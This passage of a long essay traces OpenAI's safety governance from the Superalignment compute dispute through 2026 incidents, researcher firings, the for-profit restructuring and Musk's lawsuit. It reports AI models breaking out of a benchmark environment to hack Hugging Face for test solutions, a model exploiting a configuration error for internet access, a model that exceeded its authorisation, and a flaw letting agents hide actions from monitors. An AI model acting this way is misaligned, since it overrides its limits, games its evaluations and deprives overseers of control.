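Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's earlier alignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is processing power, which mostly means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. This was a large commitment because other teams wanted the same chips. Leike wrote that it was "not a small amount" and that he was impressed, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

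*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, who supplied much of Sutskever's evidence against Altman, was also involved in the decisions, the sources said. If they are right, an executive could share Sutskever's worries about Altman and still refuse his team's requests for compute.

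Farrow and Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that the team received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of their article. OpenAI disputes part of that account and did not respond to Kahn in 2024. The two reports may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. The first account implies that a public promise depended on Sutskever's relationship with his colleagues, while the second implies that his standing wasn't enough to secure the chips even before he left.

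Despite the compute shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a system more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

### What "secured to date" allowed

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have received much less than a fifth of the company's computing power, because the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. OpenAI kept buying more, so that fixed amount would become a smaller share every year.

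In its announcement, OpenAI also spread the commitment "over the next four years" without explaining how. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that its total doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
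|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total (invented) | 100 units | 200 units | 400 units | 800 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | about 1.3% | about 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | about 0.3% | about 2.1% |

The team lasted less than a year, so only the first column applies to it. A share of 1–2% would break the promise under either of the first two readings. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule when it closed the team. The wording allows that reading, though hardly anybody in July 2023 would have understood the promise that way, and Leike presumably didn't.

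OpenAI could also count other teams' compute toward the promise, because it had dedicated the compute to solving the problem and expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. In the summer of 2024, after US senators had asked about the promise, Altman described it as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This version was larger because it was no longer limited to compute secured by 2023. It was also vaguer, since work to stop a chatbot from giving rude answers could count as a safety effort.

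Leike and Sutskever could have asked, and maybe did ask, for a written schedule, a definition of what counted and a named person who had to approve any shortfall. Without those terms, the team had to negotiate for its chips every quarter with managers who had other uses for them.

### The departures of 2024

Safety researchers began leaving before the compute dispute became public. Kahn counted at least six in the months before May 2024, besides Sutskever and Leike, and more followed later in the year. The best-known researchers who left gave quite different reasons.

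| Person | Work at OpenAI | Announced or left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | He "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | 14 May 2024 | A new project; he said he was confident in OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | 15 May 2024 | Disagreement over priorities, and a struggle for compute |
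| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment researcher | August 2024 | Hands-on alignment research at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | October 2024 | More independence and freedom to publish |

Leike explained why he left in a series of posts on Friday 17 May. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

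Sutskever's friendly farewell is weak evidence that he was content. He wrote it while OpenAI's exit agreements still put the shares of people who criticised the company at risk, and his later testimony about Altman was much less friendly. Schulman's statement is better evidence in OpenAI's favour. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders were committed to it. He said this after OpenAI had withdrawn the exit terms, when he was leaving to join a competitor.

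Brundage had followed his own 2017 advice by taking an influential job at a laboratory. After six years at OpenAI, he concluded he could do more from outside, where he could publish more freely and people would have less reason to think him biased. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI dissolved his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left about a month later.

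Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. So the disagreement was partly about research methods, and their position is defensible, since it is hard to study a system that doesn't exist yet. But their reply doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the compute and then refused it.

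The resignations probably helped lead OpenAI's board to create a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, less than two weeks after Leike's posts. Altman was a member at first but left that September, when OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The Superalignment team never had that power. However, the people who had made the issue urgent had left OpenAI and were no longer there to brief the committee.

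### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the ban existed. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity they had already earned. Employees also heard that they would lose this equity if they refused to sign. For many, it was worth more than everything else they owned.

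Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to talk, though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. On 17 May, the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox.

The next day Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing the paperwork. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew, but he was responsible for the terms either way. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or cancel their vested equity.

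Private objections had achieved far less. According to Piper's reporting, some departing employees asked for more time or for legal advice, and OpenAI pressed them to sign quickly and reminded them that their equity was at stake. Altman said that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month before the Vox story appeared. If so, somebody inside had probably noticed the problem, and the terms might have changed without the story, though probably more slowly and perhaps only for people who left later.

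Bad publicity seems to have worked best where OpenAI had little reason to resist. The company lost almost nothing by dropping the exit terms, and keeping them would have made every new hire nervous. Chips, however, were expensive and scarce, and there is no sign that Kahn's article on the missing compute, which appeared four days after Piper's first article, got anybody more of them.

### The right to warn

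On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

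- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- freedom for current and former staff to discuss risks publicly, with protection for trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

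OpenAI had conceded most of the first point two weeks earlier. It could also point to the whistleblower hotline its board had announced in March, although a company-run hotline doesn't give employees a route to an independent body. The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee might be wrong about that or give a competitor something valuable. The signatories answered that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own secrets are dangerous.

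A California law in force since January 2026 provides some of this protection. It bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't cover conversations with outside safety researchers, which became important that autumn.

### What insiders can point to

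OpenAI's safety staff had more influence than the record of 2024 suggests. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages over nine months while Brundage and others studied how people might misuse it. OpenAI also spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Both delays were short, and much less money was at stake than now.

Staff also wrote the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023. It defined categories of severe risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and levels of danger within each. Under the original version, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated "critical". A researcher who wanted to stop a release could now cite the company's own rule, a stronger argument than a personal appeal to Altman. Like Google, though, OpenAI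 could rewrite its framework.

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches. These reports tell outsiders what the company tested and what it found. He resigned in 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture of moving quickly from launch to launch rather than a missing rule.

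Robinson told the podcaster Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson had said in response to his essay that the company pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI could give recent examples of doing so by the time the essay appeared.

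### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI system can exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions.

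About a week after OpenAI disclosed this, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

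Several news reports described the letter as a call for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, more accurately described it as a request to prepare for one. Asking only for preparation made the letter easier to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, didn't know what form the tools should take.

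The signatories of the 2026 letter had much more authority than the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. But it asked a government to act and required nothing of the companies, so their executives could sign it without changing their own plans, whereas the 2024 letter had asked employers to give up control over what their staff could say.

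The letter may still have helped staff who wanted OpenAI to slow down, because they could now point out in meetings that the chief scientist had signed a public statement on the subject. Altman said the same week that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In September, he publicly agreed with Amodei that they needed to pace frontier AI development, and said this had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks.

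### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed down three times in the ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI moved it into environments without internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them.

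In late September The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Security incidents best explain the two pauses. Safety staff had been asking for more caution for years, and the pauses came only after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company. The September pause followed directly from a breach. *Pacing the Frontier* is a weaker explanation, because its signatories hadn't asked any company to pause.

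Staff deserve more credit for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because somebody at OpenAI had to design a test that could reveal the problem, run it and report an unwelcome result. However, OpenAI was making that decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, with training suspended and California's attorney general investigating. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless even for an executive who cared only about the company's legal costs. The test result might have counted for less without these pressures.

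Outside scrutiny also mattered, and depended partly on OpenAI's staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack and showed how large it was. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's main technical contact there. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

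### The October firings

On 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. No public evidence connects the firings to the resumption of training. The company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal.

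OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. They deny wrongdoing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave him no details. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

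Current reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The three had warned that new designs might make models more capable but much harder to monitor. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models' written reasoning.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Model designs are valuable trade secrets, and a company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives them away. Disappearing messages look suspicious, but Sutskever had used one for his memo to the board. OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming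 document with three outside researchers.

The firings could weaken safety staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest course is to say less to outside evaluators. Balesni, Korbak and Wang made a similar point in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and published the letter on 8 October. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Going public got them a reply, but the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

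On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's "model pause" until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had announced eight days earlier that it had resumed training.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces this problem and that it had been open about its own incidents. No court has tested the allegations. The suit came too late to explain the pauses. Unlike employees, though, the state can demand documents and ask a judge to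 impose changes.

On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge, which he understood as a promise of the same access employees have. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

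## OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already helped change OpenAI's plans once when he sued it in November 2026. In 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more ordinary for-profit company, which meant rewriting the arrangement that put a nonprofit in charge. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could object because they supervise charities under state law. Elon Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, also tried to stop the change, relying mostly on what he said his co-founders had promised him.

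### The founders' quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations would ever pay for the computers they needed. They discussed setting up a for-profit company to raise more money, but argued over who would control it. According to emails released in later litigation, Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. In September Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. In the same email Sutskever asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

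Musk answered that he'd had enough. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Musk tried again a few months later. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes two proposals, one for a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and one for making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. It dates both to early 2018, though the emails indicate that the argument over shares took place in 2017. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

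Few advisers to a laboratory have been as well placed as Musk. He had co-founded OpenAI, sat on its board and provided much of its funding, which he could credibly threaten to withdraw. But his donations gave him no right to appoint the chief executive or veto a change in OpenAI's legal form, so his influence lasted only as long as the others needed his money or wanted him involved. It did have some effect for a while, because OpenAI remained purely a nonprofit until 2019. OpenAI then set up the capped-profit company that Holden Karnofsky refused to support, and it did not need Musk's consent to do so.

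### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 deal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and spend money on causes such as health and education, but it would no longer control the business. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed that part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

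| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The new company's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| What the nonprofit gets | Whatever is left above the limits | Shares, with the number undecided | About 26% of the company |

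OpenAI therefore dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but still removed the limits on investors' returns. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete that regulators had let OpenAI "kill its profit caps", subject to some conditions. The figure of about 26% comes from San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

Whether 26% is a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old limits on investors' returns added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the company paid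 out about $1.35 trillion.

The restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if AGI turns out to be enormously valuable, which is the outcome the limits were meant to address. The example leaves out two things: OpenAI could issue more shares, which could shrink the nonprofit's 26%, and the nonprofit has a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

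Jennings, who had more authority than Karnofsky had in 2019, did at least check the price this time. She hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta agreed not to object on condition that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

### What the attorneys general obtained

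OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California has authority over charities that operate or hold assets there. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (January 2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked OpenAI how it meant to transfer assets out of the charity.

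Both officials published what they obtained. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, is the more detailed of the two documents. Its main terms on control and safety are that:

- the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them;
- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits;
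- the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair may not be one of the company's directors, but can attend all their meetings and see the information they get;
- the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

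The nonprofit has a 26% stake in the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the company also needs its written approval to sell major assets or give any other shareholders a vote on directors.

Many of these terms preserve powers the nonprofit already had, including the safety committee's authority over releases. But OpenAI could previously have changed that authority without telling anyone outside the company. The state officials now require it to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, and either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

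The terms still allow the nonprofit's board to surrender its Class N shares. The attorney general would get three weeks' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to rely on his general powers over charities. The rule about considering only the mission depends on the directors recognising a safety question. They could easily regard releasing a model early, ahead of a rival, as a commercial matter.

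Critics worried most that the nonprofit's directors could also be the company's directors, and so would be supervising themselves. Delaware and California required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the deal. The first chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, just before the deadline, and would count as the second such director if he stays off the company's board.

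Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but Class N shares wouldn't have made the dismissal last, because the nonprofit's board could remove all the company's directors and still find nobody willing to work for their replacements.

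California also bargained for its own interests. The first term in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs. An official who answers to voters will bargain for things that have little to do with AI risk, and may be reluctant to push a large employer hard.

### Who changed the terms

The evidence of influence is strongest for the attorneys general. Jennings's office wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI said much the same in May 2025, saying it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices, so the evidence doesn't rest only on elected officials, who like to take credit. A signed document also sets out the terms. OpenAI could have fought the two states in court, but it didn't have time.

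In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Investors are probably why OpenAI wanted to restructure at all, and why the limits on their returns disappeared. But their deadline also put the attorneys general in a strong position to ask for conditions, because they could hold up the deal and every month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing the money.

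Microsoft, which had a contract with OpenAI and, since 2019, a veto over mergers, negotiated for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that it kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Under the companies' written agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and in return OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

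The effect of the open letters is harder to determine. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, sent both attorneys general a letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking them to stop the conversion. OpenAI announced its change of plan about two weeks later.

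The timing fits, but the officials had already been investigating for months. OpenAI's mention of civic leaders is some evidence that the wider campaign mattered. OpenAI also answered the petition formally, complaining in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Less evidence connects the former employees' letter to any particular term of the restructuring. Still, its signatories sensibly wrote to people who could block the deal rather than to Altman, whom several of them knew. They could also put their inside knowledge to good use by explaining to state lawyers how OpenAI worked.

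No public evidence links a private appeal by an old friend or colleague to any change in the terms of the restructuring. Such conversations leave few traces, so one may have helped, but neither OpenAI's May 2025 explanation nor the attorneys general's documents mention one.

Among old associates, Musk tried hardest to influence the restructuring, and he did so publicly, mainly through a lawsuit. In February 2025 he and a group of investors also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but its board turned them down. The offer may have made it harder for OpenAI to put a low value on the nonprofit's stake, though neither attorney general credited it with that effect.

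### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He said that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular charitable purpose and had to use it for that. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain open source and a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking the trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Most reports put his donations at $38 million, though some from early 2025 put them at about $44 million or $45 million.

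Fortune (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case went on. She called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear but sufficient for a trial.

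The evidence most awkward for OpenAI was Brockman's personal journal, excerpts of which the lawsuit made public. In autumn 2017 he wrote about wanting to get away from Musk. He also accepted that Musk could rightly complain that the others hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, but without him. OpenAI said Musk's side had taken the excerpts out of context. Law360 reported that when authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright also asked for the journal, OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy".

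Brockman's private journal is good evidence of what he felt at the time, and he seems to have felt uneasy. It is much weaker evidence of a legal obligation, because people can feel guilty about letting a friend down without owing him anything a court would enforce.

OpenAI's main defense was that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. Its lawyers also argued that OpenAI had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed a commercial structure to raise the billions that advanced AI costs, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) recounts. They called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. Musk's own demands in 2017 helped them, because he had wanted to own most of a for-profit OpenAI, which weakened his argument that it could never be one. One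 of Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that Microsoft had done "extensive diligence" on OpenAI and found no conditions on Musk's donations.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding who was right. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict form began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The charitable trust claim met that deadline only if Musk had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, three years before he sued.

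The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the claims. The jurors didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had made or broken a charitable promise. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. He does not seem to have done so, although some headlines imply that he has. Other claims in the case, mostly about competition law, are still open, so he needs the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he lost before he can appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the case, reports that he asked for one on 19 May. By early autumn the judge hadn't entered it and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal.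 In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. xAI did file an appeal, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict that any appeal by Musk would be difficult, DW reported, because when he should have known about the breach is a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. In July she appointed a mediator, so the two sides may settle first.

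### "Built on trust"

At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman was "built on trust" and that the two had been very close, according to Fortune (2025). This explanation is believable, but relying on trust was also Musk's biggest problem. A contract would have stated any conditions on his money, and he wouldn't have needed Brockman's journal to show what everyone had understood.

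Relying on trust probably also delayed Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's lawyers pointed out that he had been complaining publicly about Microsoft and OpenAI since at least 2020. People who think they have an understanding with old friends often complain for a while before calling a lawyer, and the deadline for suing passes in the meantime. If Musk had held a written right to approve any change of structure, he would have known exactly when OpenAI violated it.

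OpenAI's agreement with California rules out this sort of dispute. One clause provides that no other understandings, "oral or otherwise", bind either side, so a friendly assurance from an OpenAI executive to Bonta's staff during the negotiations would not be binding unless it is in the text. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing, so neither Bonta nor his successors need a good relationship with Altman for it to remain in force, though his successors will still have to be willing to enforce it.

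## Anthropic: leaving to found a company with trusted colleagues

Like Elon Musk, Dario Amodei relied on Sam Altman's word and came to regret it. Amodei, who directed OpenAI's research, thought Altman had agreed to protect the most important promise in OpenAI's charter, then found that a contract with Microsoft undercut it. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues they trusted. Together they founded Anthropic, where people worried about AI risk would run the laboratory themselves instead of having to win over a chief executive.

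### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

People call this promise the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A laboratory just behind a rival has less reason to skip tests if it has already agreed to help the winner. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI, and the charter gave outsiders no right to enforce the promise.

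In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment. According to the New Yorker profile that thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

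Microsoft did get a veto over mergers, but it is unclear what Altman knew when he made his promise. He may have agreed sincerely without checking the contract. Either way, Amodei had persuaded the chief executive, who had the authority to refuse Microsoft's terms, and the agreement still failed within months because a large investor wanted something else.

His figure of 80% is an exaggeration. The charter promised assistance, and OpenAI could have assisted without a merger by sharing its research or halting its own training runs. But a merger is the surest way to end a race between two companies, and an investor that wanted to block a merger would probably object to the other kinds of help too.

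OpenAI has never acted on the clause. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". The profile's reporters thought this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing, but it carried on. By April 2026 it had published new principles that no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Sharing it is a reasonable answer to the fear that one group will become too powerful, but it doesn't address the fear of a hurried race, which was the reason for the clause.

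OpenAI came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival on the weekend after its board dismissed Altman in 2023. Ilya Sutskever didn't know which side had raised the idea, but Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. If the talks had gone further, Microsoft could presumably have used the veto that Amodei had objected to four years earlier.

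### Why Amodei left

Amodei's departure had a lot to do with safety, but also with credit, rank and a bad relationship with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The most detailed account is Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026). She interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people close to the companies' leaders.

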